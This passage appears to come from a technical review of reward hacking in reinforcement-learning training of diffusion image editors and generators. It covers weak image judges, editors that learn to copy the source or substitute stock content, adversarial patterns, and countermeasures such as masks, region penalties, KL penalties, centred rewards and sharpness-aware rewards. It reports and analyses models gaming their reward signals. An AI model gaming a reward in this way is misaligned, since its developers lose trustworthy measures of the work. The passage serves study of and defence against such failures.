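The judge in these runs was not instructed to grade preservation, but a test by Wu and colleagues suggests that rewriting its prompt would probably not fix the problem. They gave the same judge 100,000 pairs of source and edited images, along with the mask, and told it to compare the backgrounds pixel by pixel. Its scores correlated at 0.04 with the signal-to-noise ratio and −0.02 with SSIM, a measure that compares brightness, contrast and local structure. The two pixel measures correlated at 0.70 with each other. The judge gave scores of 9 or 10 even to some pairs with severe pixel differences.

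Comparisons with human grades support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues had people grade edits from 1 to 5 and balanced the test set so that each grade was equally common. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer judge, was off by an average of 0.66 points for execution (whether the editor carried out the instruction) and 1.12 points for consistency (whether everything else stayed the same). Its consistency grades were barely more accurate than giving every edit a 3, which would produce an average error of 1.2. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B did no better on consistency, with an error of 1.14.

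*PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why judges may miss unwanted changes. Judges attend mainly to the overall meaning of a scene and may overlook changes to markings, textures or the features that identify an individual. A judge also has to work out which changes the instruction requires. If the instruction is to turn a frog's head, the leaf behind the head may have to change too, but the spots on the frog's back should not. Close-ups help the judge check the spots, but the judge needs the whole scene to decide whether the leaf should change.

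On EditReward-Bench, a set of comparisons about which of two edits better preserved the source, Qwen3.5-9B agreed with people in 39.8 per cent of cases. That is below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, presumably because the judge often gave both edits the same score, which counts as an error unless people also rated them equal. The small version of EditScore, a judge built specifically for edits, agreed with people in 59.1 per cent of cases, and a version about ten times larger was no more accurate, at 58.6 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model, reached 82.7 per cent.

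Two groups trained better judges in different ways. Zhao and colleagues observed that models describe differences between pictures better than they grade edits. They had one model list the differences and another use that list to grade each edit. They trained a small judge on 370,000 examples produced this way, and its consistency error was 0.73 points.

Li and colleagues used close-ups during training. A "student" judge saw only the full source and edited images, wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. Two "teacher" copies of the model processed the same reasoning, one with matching close-ups from both images and the other with the close-ups and the full images. The student learned to match both the teachers' predictions and the reference scores. Training on reference scores alone raised the 9B model's agreement from 39.8 to 67.3 per cent, and the full method raised it to 80.6 per cent.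 A 27B version reached 84.7 per cent.

### When the editor stops editing

The obvious remedy for drift is to reward similarity to the source as well, but this can produce the opposite hack. Without a fidelity term the editor drifts, and with a badly weighted one it can earn a high reward by returning the source almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues met both problems in the same project. They defined a similarity score that covers only the pixels outside the mask:

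r_sim = ½ · SSIM + ½ · min(PSNR / 40, 1)

The reward was a weighted sum of the judge's grade and a similarity score based on PSNR (the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels) and SSIM (which is 1 for identical pictures). When both weights were 0.5, similarity rose rapidly, the editing score collapsed, and the editor eventually produced outputs with no visible edit.

Weighting the judge's grade and similarity to the source equally could reward an editor for copying the source. On GEdit-Bench, the original Qwen editor had a PSNR of 19.5 and an SSIM of 0.66, which gives a similarity score of about 0.57, while a copy of the source gets 1. The judge's grade was the average of editing effect and visual quality, so a copy of a good photograph could still get half the maximum grade. Suppose the judge gives a normal edit 0.8 and a copy 0.5. With equal weights, the edit scores 0.69 overall and the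 copy 0.75. With the weights that Wu and colleagues adopted, 0.8 for the judge and 0.2 for similarity, the edit scores 0.75 and the copy 0.60.

They attribute the collapse to a difference in sensitivity. The similarity score rises with every small reduction in editing, while the judge often gives the resulting images the same grade. Among edits with equal grades, the one that changes the image least then has the highest advantage. An editor could also earn full similarity by changing only what lies inside the mask, but that is harder to learn than changing nothing.

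### Constraining each region separately

The similarity score is one number for the whole picture, so it doesn't tell the editor where it went wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore added two penalties that act directly on regions of the latent. They depend on the training method, DiffusionNFT, which converts each edit's relative reward into a weight r between 0 and 1. The program adds noise to the finished edit and compares the denoiser's prediction before the update, x_old, with its current prediction, x_new. It forms two mixtures:

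x⁺ = (1 − β) x_old + β x_new

x⁻ = (1 + β) x_old − β x_new

Training fits x⁺ to the edit with weight r and x⁻ to the same edit with weight 1 − r. This moves x_new toward a good edit and, because x⁻ moves in the opposite direction from x_new, away from a bad one.

The penalties, with s as the source latent and d as the distance within one region, are

P⁺ = max(0, d_outside(x⁺, s) − τ⁺)

P⁻ = max(0, τ⁻ − d_inside(x⁻, s))

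For successful edits, P⁺ penalises any difference outside the mask beyond a small tolerance τ⁺. For unsuccessful edits, P⁻ is meant to prevent the editor from changing too little inside the mask. τ⁻ is the distance between the source and the editor's output. The table shows the Qwen editor's scores, which are out of 10 on GEdit-Bench and out of 5 on ImgEdit-Bench.

| Training | GEdit score | GEdit PSNR | ImgEdit score | ImgEdit PSNR |
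|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 19.5 | 3.70 | 17.6 |
| Judge only | 7.74 | 18.2 | 3.73 | 16.4 |
| Judge and similarity | 7.73 | 20.2 | 3.73 | 17.8 |
| Judge, similarity and P⁺ | 7.69 | 22.6 | 3.69 | 19.4 |
| Judge, similarity, P⁺ and P⁻ | 7.75 | 22.3 | 3.79 | 19.1 |
| Judge, P⁺ and P⁻ | 7.73 | 21.1 | 3.78 | 18.1 |

The similarity reward more than reversed the drift caused by judge-only training, and P⁺ brought a further improvement of about the same size. PSNR was part of the reward, so its rise could simply reflect optimization for that metric. LPIPS was not part of the reward, and it also improved on GEdit-Bench, from 0.185 for the original editor to 0.162 for the full method, while Edit-R1 worsened it to 0.214. The volunteers gave the full method an average rank of 1.4. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence because they come from a larger model in the same family as the training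 judge.

Wu and colleagues describe P⁻ as forcing larger edits, but the published formula appears to do the opposite. For example, if β = 1 and a single value is 0 in the source and 1 in both the old prediction and the finished edit, then τ⁻ is 1. A bolder new prediction of 1.5 makes x⁻ 0.5, which is too close to the source, so the penalty applies. Moving the new prediction back to 1 removes the penalty. Scores rose by 0.06 on one benchmark and 0.10 on the other when they added P⁻, but differences that small could come from chance variation between training runs.

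### Making execution a condition

Zhao and colleagues had a judge that graded consistency directly, and they still ran into copying. They rescaled its grades for execution, E, and consistency, C, to run from 0 to 1, and first used the equal sum

R = 0.5 · C + 0.5 · E

The editor, a version of Qwen-Image-Edit, learned to return pictures nearly identical to the source. They explain that raising consistency was much easier than improving execution. Their replacement, which they call Consistency-Modulated Execution, multiplies the grades:

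R = E · (0.6 + 0.4 · C)

Suppose the instruction is to turn a frog's head towards the camera. The editor makes a clumsy attempt that gets 0.25 for execution and 0.5 for consistency. A copy of the source gets 0 for execution and 1 for consistency. Under the equally weighted sum, the attempt scores 0.375 and the copy scores 0.5, so training favours the copy. Under the product, the attempt scores 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.2 and the copy scores 0.

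On an easy instruction, copying would score lower than a good edit even under the equally weighted sum, because a good edit might get 1 for execution and 0.75 for consistency, for a reward of 0.875. The hack probably starts with hard instructions, where attempts get low grades, and then spreads to easier ones because the same model weights produce every edit.

| Reward | GEdit: instruction | GEdit: quality | GEdit: overall | ImgEdit |
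|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| 0.5 E + 0.5 C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 E + 0.4 C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| E · (0.6 + 0.4 C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

With the equal sum, the score for following instructions fell almost to zero while visual quality peaked, as expected from copies of good photographs. Shifting the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 reduced the damage but still left the editor worse than before training. The product works better because the reward for consistency depends on execution. A small gain in C raises the reward by 0.4 · E times that gain, which is zero for a copy, while a gain in E always raises it by at least 0.6 times the gain.

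However, the product leaves more room for drift. An edit that carries out the instruction perfectly but ruins everything else earns 0.6, the same as an edit with perfect consistency and an execution score of 0.6. The comparison of reward formulas does not measure drift separately, so it shows that the product prevents copying but not how well the product preserves the source.

### Comparing descriptions instead of pictures

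Advertising images pose a similar problem, because the editor has to place a product in a new scene without altering its shape, logo or label. Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, trained a Qwen editor for this task with several rewards. For one of them, they cut the product out of the source and edited images, embedded both cut-outs with SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, and rewarded the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The editor learned to reproduce the input image, even though this reward ignored the background and so in principle left the editor free to change the scene.

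The researchers tested this reward for comparison with their own, which they call a cyclic reward. The products were synthetic, so each source image came with the written description that had produced it. Qwen3-VL wrote a new description of the product in the edited image, and the reward was

R = ⟨φ(c_original), φ(c_edited)⟩

where c stands for a description, φ gives its SigLIP 2 text embedding, and the brackets denote cosine similarity. A second reward, with equal weight, came from a text-reading system that compared the words on the edited product with the correct ones and counted wrong characters.

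The table compares the original editor with versions trained on different rewards. EditReward is a general judge of edits trained on human preferences. The DINO column gives the similarity of the cut-outs as measured by DINO, a separate vision network. The last three columns give grades out of 10 from GPT-5.1, and the overall grade also includes the accuracy of the product's text.

| Training reward | DINO similarity | Product consistency | Aesthetics and instruction | Overall |
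|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 8.46 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| Image similarity | 0.88 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| EditReward | 0.78 | 8.76 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Cyclic | 0.80 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

The editor that had learned to copy the source got the highest DINO score, even though DINO was not part of the reward. Using a separate network does not protect against this hack if that network also measures similarity to the source. Only the grade for aesthetics and instruction revealed the failure. It fell by almost 3 points, but after averaging, the overall grade differed by only 0.2.

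Khanna and colleagues don't explain why the cyclic reward doesn't lead to copying. A copy of the source shows the right product with the right words, so it should score very well. A likely reason is that a faithful edit scores just as well. The description of a blue shampoo bottle need not change when the bottle moves to a bathroom shelf, so making the picture more like the source adds little or nothing to the reward. By contrast, the similarity between image embeddings also depends on lighting and viewing angle, so it keeps rising until the edit is an exact copy.

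Like the LLaVA reward that led to the painted numbers, the cyclic reward compares a written description with a reference text. The editor might exploit it in a similar way, perhaps by adding words to the image that make the description match. The cyclic reward's overall advantage over EditReward was only 0.03 points, though it reduced errors in the product's text by about a quarter.

### Training on preservation alone

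A judge that detects small changes accurately could make pixel comparisons unnecessary. Li and colleagues used their judges' preservation scores to train Qwen-Image-2.1, a newer editor, with GRPO. GPT-6.1 Sol then graded how well the edits avoided unrequested changes. On GEdit-Bench, the grade rose from 8.86 to 8.99 out of 10 with the 27B judge. On KRIS-Bench, which includes instructions that require reasoning, it rose from 3.67 to 4.07 out of 5. Most of the other judges they tried made preservation worse on GEdit-Bench. The judge from *Trust Your Critic* lowered the grade from 8.86 to 8.75, although in that paper it had worked as part of a reward that also required the editor to carry out the instruction.

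These benchmark grades measure only preservation, so a copy of the source would get full marks. The gains are small enough that some of them could come from the trained editor making slightly smaller edits. Li and colleagues show examples in which the editor carried out the instruction, but ruling this out would require also grading how well it carries out instructions on the same benchmarks.

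## Constraints that tie the edit to its source or to the original model

A constraint that stops an editor from replacing the source image must not make it copy the source instead, and vice versa. Some constraints compare the edit with its source. Others compare the trained editor with the reference model, the editor before reward training. A third approach changes the reward or the penalty so that pictures the classifier misjudges gain less. Researchers have tested comparisons with the source on editors, but the main experiments on the other methods use text-to-image generators, which start from a prompt and have no source image to preserve. In those experiments, a constraint succeeds if the pictures stay varied, attractive and true to the prompt, even if the generator draws a different version of the subject each time.

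### Noise strength

The simplest way to keep more of the source is to add less noise to it. At a strength of 0.2, Stable Diffusion 1.5's standard schedule multiplies the source latent by about 0.87 and the random noise by about 0.5. If both start with the same variance, the source then contributes about three times as much variance as the noise. At 0.4, the strength that Astrom and colleagues used for backpropagation, it contributes only about three quarters as much.

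A lower strength also gives the denoiser fewer steps in which to change the picture, but it does not force a trained denoiser to use what is left of the photograph. If the ORACLE runs used the strength of 0.4 listed for backpropagation, the editor drew unrecognisable replacements even though the latent still contained much of each photograph. An even lower strength would confine the editor to the last denoising steps, which mainly control fine texture. This may prevent it from drawing a new frog, but it would still allow adversarial changes, which need only fine texture.

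### Penalties on distance from the source

A distance penalty acts on the output directly. With LPIPS as the distance and w as its weight, the reward becomes

R = L(x′, y) − L(x, y) − w · LPIPS(x, x′)

Astrom and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind and found that it was often too strong early in training, pushing rewards below zero before the editor had learned anything useful.

DDPO compares each reward with an average, so a negative reward does no harm by itself, and subtracting the same penalty from every edit would leave the updates unchanged. The harm comes from differences in the penalty between edits. Suppose w is 10 and an untrained editor makes four edits of one photograph. They change the frog logit by −0.2, −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and their LPIPS distances are 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25. The rewards are −1.7, −1.9, −2.0 and −2.4. The only edit that raises the frog logit gets the lowest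 reward, so the update teaches the editor to change the photograph less, regardless of the effect on recognition.

The penalty also covers some drift that the editor can hardly avoid. Ram and Elavazhagan measured an average LPIPS of 0.12 at strength 0.2 and 0.22 at strength 0.4 when they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make no change. With w at 10, that drift alone would add between 1.2 and 2.2 logits to the penalty.

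One remedy is a schedule that starts w at zero and raises it during training. However, the editor may learn to substitute content before the penalty applies. Small changes to its weights may then not lead back to a faithful edit, because pictures halfway between a stock frog and the real one could score worse than either. The reverse schedule would train the editor to reproduce its source first and introduce the classifier afterwards. That avoids early substitution, but it starts training near the copying that Wu's and Zhao's groups struggled to train out of their editors.

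A threshold seems more promising. The penalty becomes w · max(0, LPIPS − τ), with τ set near the untuned editor's usual drift. With τ at 0.20, the four rewards in the example are −0.2, −0.1, 0 and −0.4. The edit with the best logit is still penalized for its extra drift, but the other three now rank in order of their logits. Wu and colleagues' penalty on changes outside the mask has a similar tolerance, and it improved fidelity in a real editor. The training program could also adjust w as it runs, raising it whenever the average distance exceeds τ and lowering it otherwise. Because this limits only the average, the editor could still replace a few photographs completely.

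A hard limit applies to every photograph, for example by clipping each pixel of the edit to within 8 brightness levels of the source. No editor can turn a snake into a frog under that limit. But a pattern that changes each pixel by one level can be enough to raise a logit sharply, so a tight pixel limit blocks substitution and leaves adversarial changes as the easiest way to earn reward. A looser limit based on LPIPS lets the editor make the animal clearer, but also lets it add a small invented detail that hardly affects the LPIPS average.

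### Masks

A mask protects chosen regions completely. If m is 1 where the editor may work and 0 elsewhere, the final picture is

x″ = m · x′ + (1 − m) · x

and every pixel outside the mask comes straight from the photograph. The guarantee is exact only when the program combines the pictures as pixels. If it combines latents, the decoder still alters fine detail everywhere.

A mask does not protect the frog itself, and when an animal is camouflaged, someone has to find it before drawing the mask. A mask that follows the animal's outline leaks part of the label, because it gives the editor the animal's shape, which may be enough to identify it. A rectangular mask leaks less of the label but also protects less of the image.

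Masks can also prevent good edits. A mask around the animal would have ruled out the blurred and simplified backgrounds in the three edits that Astrom and colleagues considered good. When attributes need protection instead of regions, as with the constrained guidance on chest X-rays, a list of other classifier scores can replace the mask, but it protects only the attributes on the list.

### Why training on reward alone collapses

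Constraints based on the reference model come from work on image generators, which have no source image to compare the output with. The argument that some constraint is needed rests partly on a lemma that Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) call the inevitability of reward hacking, in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

For a prompt c, a generator's expected reward is the average of r(x, c) over the pictures it draws, weighted by their probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, and it equals that value only if all the probability is on the highest-scoring picture. The generator that maximizes expected reward therefore always draws the same picture for a given prompt.

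Clark and colleagues saw reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. They tried to prevent it by randomly switching off more than 95 per cent of the reward model during training, but the pictures still collapsed. Jena and colleagues explain that the reward, averaged over all the random ways of switching parts off, is still a fixed function of the picture, so the lemma applies to it too.

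The lemma assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, that training reaches the optimum, and that the objective contains only the reward. If several pictures tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is also optimal. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, since LoRA restricts what the generator can learn and training stops early. Jena and colleagues still saw a severe loss of variety with LoRA.

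The lemma holds for a reward of any quality, including a perfect one. With a perfect reward, the generator would collapse onto the best possible picture for each prompt. Its output would lack variety but would still do well on what the reward was meant to measure. "Reward hacking" in this lemma means loss of variety, so the result doesn't refute Clark and colleagues' view that bad rewards cause bad pictures.

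For an editor, the condition c includes the source image. Producing the same edit of a given photograph every time is harmless, because a user needs only one good edit. Collapse is harmful when the reward ignores the source, because the same frog image then gets the highest reward for every frog photograph. If the reward compares the edit with its source, the highest-reward image can differ for each photograph. The lemma still holds, but the collapse it predicts no longer matters much.

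*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines hackability in a way closer to ordinary usage: a reward is hackable if some generator that maximises it does worse than the reference model by the true standard. Whether that happens depends on the reward and the starting model, so hacking in this sense is not inevitable.

### The KL penalty

The usual constraint on generators penalises departures from the reference model. It measures them by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

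KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x′) log( p(x′) / q(x′) )

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Applied to an editor, training then maximises

E_p[r(x′)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the trained editor's distribution over edits of one photograph, p_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best p has a simple form. Since r equals β log(e^(r/β)), the two terms combine into

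−β Σ p(x′) log( p(x′) / (p_ref(x′) · e^(r(x′)/β)) )

Let Z be the sum of p_ref(x′) · e^(r(x′)/β) over all possible edits, and define

p*(x′) = p_ref(x′) · e^(r(x′)/β) / Z

The objective is then β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when p equals p*. The optimal editor's probability for each edit is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

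Suppose the reference model edits a frog photograph faithfully 90 per cent of the time and substitutes a stock frog 10 per cent of the time. The faithful edit has a reward of 1 and the substitute has a reward of 4. At β = 1 the weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 × e⁴ = 5.46, so the substitute's share rises to 69 per cent. At β = 3 the weights are 1.26 and 0.38, and the share is 23 per cent. As β shrinks towards zero the share approaches 100 per cent, which is the collapse in the lemma. The share never falls below the original 10 per cent, however large β is.

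Raising β also slows legitimate progress, because the penalty applies in the same way whether or not an edit deserves its reward. If a careful edit of the real frog scores 1 more than a useless one, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 but only 1.4 at β = 3.

### What the reference model already does wrong

The KL penalty keeps an edit close to its source image only to the extent that the reference model does. If that model turns green frogs slightly yellow, a trained editor that does the same incurs no penalty, while one that learns to keep them green is penalized. This matters for camouflaged animals because the untuned editor in *Gaussian Glasses* already caused most of the loss in recognition, and a strong KL penalty would have kept the trained editor close to that result. A better reference model would be an editor first trained to reproduce its source, without any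 reward.

The penalty has even less effect when the prompt names the class. A generator prompted with "a clear photo of a frog" tends to draw a typical frog, so substitutes are already common in its output. Suppose they make up 60 per cent of the reference model's edits instead of 10, with the same rewards as before. Their share rises to 80 per cent at β = 3 and 97 per cent at β = 1. Switching entirely to substitutes produces a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.30 when they start at 10 per cent, but only log(1/0.6) = 0.51 when they start at 60.

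The penalty is also not a reliable defence against adversarial changes. Nobody can compute the divergence between finished pictures for a diffusion model, so Jena and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. They penalise the squared difference between the trained and original denoisers' noise predictions at each denoising step. A faint pattern changes these predictions only slightly, so it adds a penalty that is probably small compared with the increase in the logit it can produce.

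### KL penalties in text-to-image training

Within these limits, the penalty works well on generators. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two narrow rewards. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The text reward uses a text-recognition system to check whether words in the picture match the prompt. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to this type of generator, DiffusionNFT is the method that Wu and colleagues built on for editing, and CRD is Zhu and colleagues' own method. The scores in the three right-hand columns were not part of the reward.

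| Training | Reward | Score on the reward's test | Aesthetics | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text) | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | GenEval | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | GenEval | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| CRD | GenEval | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | text | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
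| Flow-GRPO with KL | text | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | text | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| CRD | text | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

For Flow-GRPO, the penalty lowered the score on the trained task by at most 0.01 and recovered most or all of the loss on the other measures. DiffusionNFT had the best text score but produced the worst pictures. The right-hand columns measure general appeal and agreement with a prompt, so an editor could improve on all of them by replacing a dull frog with a more attractive one.

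Choosing β takes a lot of compute, because each setting needs a separate run and a value that works for one editor is a poor guide to the value another needs. Jena and colleagues, who call their version λ, found that Stable Diffusion XL produced good pictures at λ = 10, while the older version 1.4 broke down at such values and did best at 0.1. Each of their runs took 32 GPU-hours.

### Centred rewards and moving references

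CRD turns the optimum into a training target. Rearranging the formula for p* gives

r(x′) = β log( p*(x′) / p_ref(x′) ) + β log Z

so the reward should match the logarithm of how much more probable each picture has become, apart from the unknown constant β log Z. Zhu and colleagues remove the constant by working with groups of pictures made from the same prompt. Z is the same for all of them, so subtracting the group average from both sides cancels it. In the frog example at β = 3, the substitute's probability rises by a factor of 2.32 and the faithful edit's falls by a factor of 0.85. The logarithms differ by 1, and 3 times 1 is the difference between the two rewards. In an editor, the group would have to share the source image as well as the prompt, because Z depends on both.

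The probability ratio in CRD uses a reference that slowly follows the model in training, while a separate KL penalty ties the model to the original generator. Zhu and colleagues change the usual form of this penalty in two ways. First, they compute it against the original generator's guided predictions, because that generator is much weaker without classifier-free guidance. For an editor with a class name in its prompt this could backfire, since guidance favours typical members of the class. Second, they multiply the penalty by the picture's reward, scaled from 0 to 1. Low-scoring pictures can then change freely, while high-scoring ones, where exploitation is most likely, stay closer to the original. The penalty would increase as much for the best faithful edits as for substitutes with equal scores.

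He and colleagues periodically replace the KL reference with a recent snapshot of the model in training. They argue that a fixed reference holds the generator back more and more as it improves. But with a moving reference, nothing limits the total change over many rounds, even if each round's change is small. In the frog example, one round at β = 3 raises the substitute's share from 10 to 23 per cent. If the resulting editor becomes the new reference, a second round raises the share to 45 per cent and a third to 69 per cent, the same share that a single round at β = 1 produces.

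Zhu and colleagues saw something like this when they let CRD's moving reference follow the trained model quickly. Training on the text reward sped up, but the model's distance from the original generator became large and unstable, and the pictures were reduced to plain words on flat backgrounds. A moving reference is probably safer when combined with a fixed one, which for an editor should be the source image.

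### Constraining some denoising steps more than others

Like the constraints so far, LoRA scaling treats all denoising steps alike. This method, from Clark and colleagues, adds only a fraction α of the trained LoRA weights to the base weights, giving θ_base + α · θ_LoRA with α between 0 and 1. Jena and colleagues show that, near the optimum and under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to penalizing distance from the original weights. A user can change α without retraining, and at α = 0 the editor is the reference model, with all of its drift.

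Jena and colleagues argue that early denoising steps settle which kind of picture appears and later steps add detail. Their own method, Annealed Importance Guidance, therefore mixes the two models' predictions in proportions that change during denoising:

γ(t) · f_base + (1 − γ(t)) · f_trained

where γ is 1 at the noisiest step and falls to 0 at the last. The original generator chooses the composition and the trained one finishes it. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants found the results more varied and better looking than those of the unconstrained generator.

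The method relies on each original composition having a high-reward picture nearby. Jena and colleagues say that this is usually true for style but may fail when the reward requires different objects or positions. An editor with a noise strength of 0.4 starts more than halfway through the usual denoising, so it skips the steps where the original model has the most influence. The final steps, which determine fine texture, use only the trained model, which leaves adversarial patterns unconstrained.

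### Small changes in the starting noise

Some methods leave the generator's weights unchanged and use the reward's gradient to adjust the random noise it starts from. An obvious way to try to limit reward hacking is to keep the new noise z close to the original z₀. This constrains the particular random numbers, not the noise strength, which sets how much noise there is.

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that such a limit is not enough. Their Proposition 1 states that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the resulting distribution of pictures. The proof replaces the image generator with a one-number process, in which each step multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise with variance σ². After T steps from two starting values z₁ and z₂, the divergence is

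KL = θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1)) · (z₁ − z₂)²

A large enough θ can make the factor in front arbitrarily large, so no single bound covers every network. But θ is fixed for any one network, and the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values approach each other. The proof therefore rules out a universal guarantee but not a guarantee for a given generator. The proof also concerns a linear process, whereas image generators are nonlinear.

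The point holds better for individual pictures, which are what an editor's user cares about. The two expected results differ by θᵀ(z₁ − z₂). With θ = 1.1 and 50 steps, a difference of 0.01 in the noise becomes 1.17 in the result. Zhai and colleagues also show real examples in which nearly identical noise produces clearly different pictures for the same prompt.

MIRA instead penalises divergence between the pictures that z and z₀ lead to. The picture from z₀ plays a part similar to a source image, which makes this the text-to-image method closest to editing. The exact divergence is out of reach, so the program adds up the squared size of the denoiser's score at each step, weighted by the step's variance. Its penalty is β(S₀ − S), where S₀ is the total for the original noise and S the total for the adjusted noise. (The score here is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable,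 not a reward.)

This substitute compares the sizes of the scores and not their directions, so two very different pictures with equal totals incur no penalty. If S exceeds S₀, the penalty becomes a bonus. A true KL divergence is never negative, but Zhai and colleagues report slightly negative values of their estimate and attribute them to sampling error.

MIRA was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 45 animal prompts. The reward was a network's prediction of aesthetic quality. DNO, an earlier method that constrains the noise, raised the average score from 5.37 to 9.04, while MIRA raised it to 5.65. MIRA's pictures stayed closer to the original generator's (a distance of 0.063, against 0.281 for DNO) and matched their prompts better (a CLIPScore of 25.96, against 22.96). People preferred MIRA's pictures in 80 per cent of comparisons, but in only 56 per cent on the larger SDXL model.

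Much of this advantage may come from optimising less. MIRA kept only about 8 per cent of DNO's gain in reward, and choosing the best of 50 ordinary pictures gave a higher average score, 6.11. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping early also improves agreement with the prompt but lowers reward. Comparing MIRA and DNO at equal reward would show how much the penalty itself contributes.

### Rewards that are less sensitive to tiny changes

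Another way to constrain an editor is to reduce what it can gain from the classifier's weak spots. At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treated reward hacking in text-to-image training as an adversarial attack on the reward model. They replace the reward with its lowest value in a small neighbourhood of the picture:

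r̃(x′) = min r(x′ + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

Suppose the worst small change to each image lowers the logit from 28 to 27 for a clear frog and from 35 to 20 for an adversarial pattern. The ordinary reward is higher for the pattern, but the flattened reward is higher for the frog.

Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so the program takes one step of length ρ down the reward's gradient. For a small ρ this amounts to

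r̃(x′) ≈ r(x′) − ρ · ‖∇r(x′)‖

which is a penalty on how steep the reward is. The program then does the same with the generator's weights, moving them slightly in the worst direction before it calculates the update. The reward model needs no retraining, but it must be differentiable.

During one training run with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward, Kim and Sim tracked the reward's sharpness, the fall in reward from x′ to the lowest-scoring nearby picture. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference models that were not part of the reward. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because sharpness and hacking could both simply increase during training.

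Flattening had a large effect on AlignProp, which trains by backpropagation. On prompts from an HPSv2 test set, AlignProp alone raised the HPSv2 score from 23.57 to 24.93 and lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. Adding flattening raised the scores to 32.02 and 21.53, respectively. It is odd that a penalty on a reward should raise that reward by 7 points, and AlignProp may have been badly tuned at the start. Gains over stronger methods were mostly much smaller. In a study, 17 people preferred the flattened versions for visual quality in 57 to 65 per cent of comparisons, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

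The neighbourhood is also tiny, since the best ρ was 0.01. If that is the length of the change to a whole picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each value moves by about 0.00001 on average. Flattening would not prevent a pattern whose effect survives such small disturbances, or a stock frog, whose logit hardly changes when a few pixels do. The robust classifier in the counterfactual experiments had the same limit and did not prevent content substitution.

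### Several judges and selective penalties

An ensemble rewards an edit only to the extent that several classifiers agree, for example by using the lowest of their scores. Most of the edits that ConvNeXt guided without a robust classifier would have scored low with an ensemble, because other classifiers did not recognise the target class in them. An editor trained against every member may eventually find patterns that raise all of their scores. It may not need such patterns if it can insert a generic frog, for example, which every competent classifier recognises.

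He and colleagues use extra judges differently. In their text-to-image training, these judges only decide which pictures should receive the KL penalty, and the generator never trains on their scores. For each picture, the program calculates

U = w(main reward) − average of w(extra judges)

where w is the share of the other pictures in the batch that it beats. The extra judges are ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic quality. Suppose a picture with an adversarial pattern beats 95 per cent of the batch on the main reward but only 40 and 50 per cent on the extra judges. Its U is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, which suggests that the main reward overrates it. He and colleagues found that penalising only the most suspicious pictures, about 10 per cent of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking. The rest could improve without restraint.

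Without changes, this gate would miss content substitution in image editing. A sharp portrait of a typical frog is attractive, so it might beat 95 per cent of the batch on the classifier's score and 90 and 85 per cent on the extra judges. Its U would then be below 0.08, and no penalty would apply. Replacing one of the extra judges with a measure of similarity to the source would help. If the portrait beat only 10 per cent of the batch on similarity and 90 per cent on the other judge, its U would be 0.45. But the gate would still apply a KL penalty, which pulls the editor back towards the reference model's usual outputs, not towards the source photograph.

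## Tests that show whether a higher score came from the source image

None of these constraints blocks every way to get a higher score, so anyone who trains an editor still has to find out how it raised its score, which can't be determined from the score alone. The most informative tests change something, such as the classifier, the label in the prompt or the source image, and measure how the edits change.

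### Accuracy before and after editing

The simplest test compares the frozen classifier's accuracy on the edited photographs with its accuracy on the same photographs unedited. An editor fails if it lowers accuracy or if it copies its source, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Comparing with the untuned editor instead can be misleading. Astrom and colleagues' best editor beat the untuned one but still did worse than no editing.

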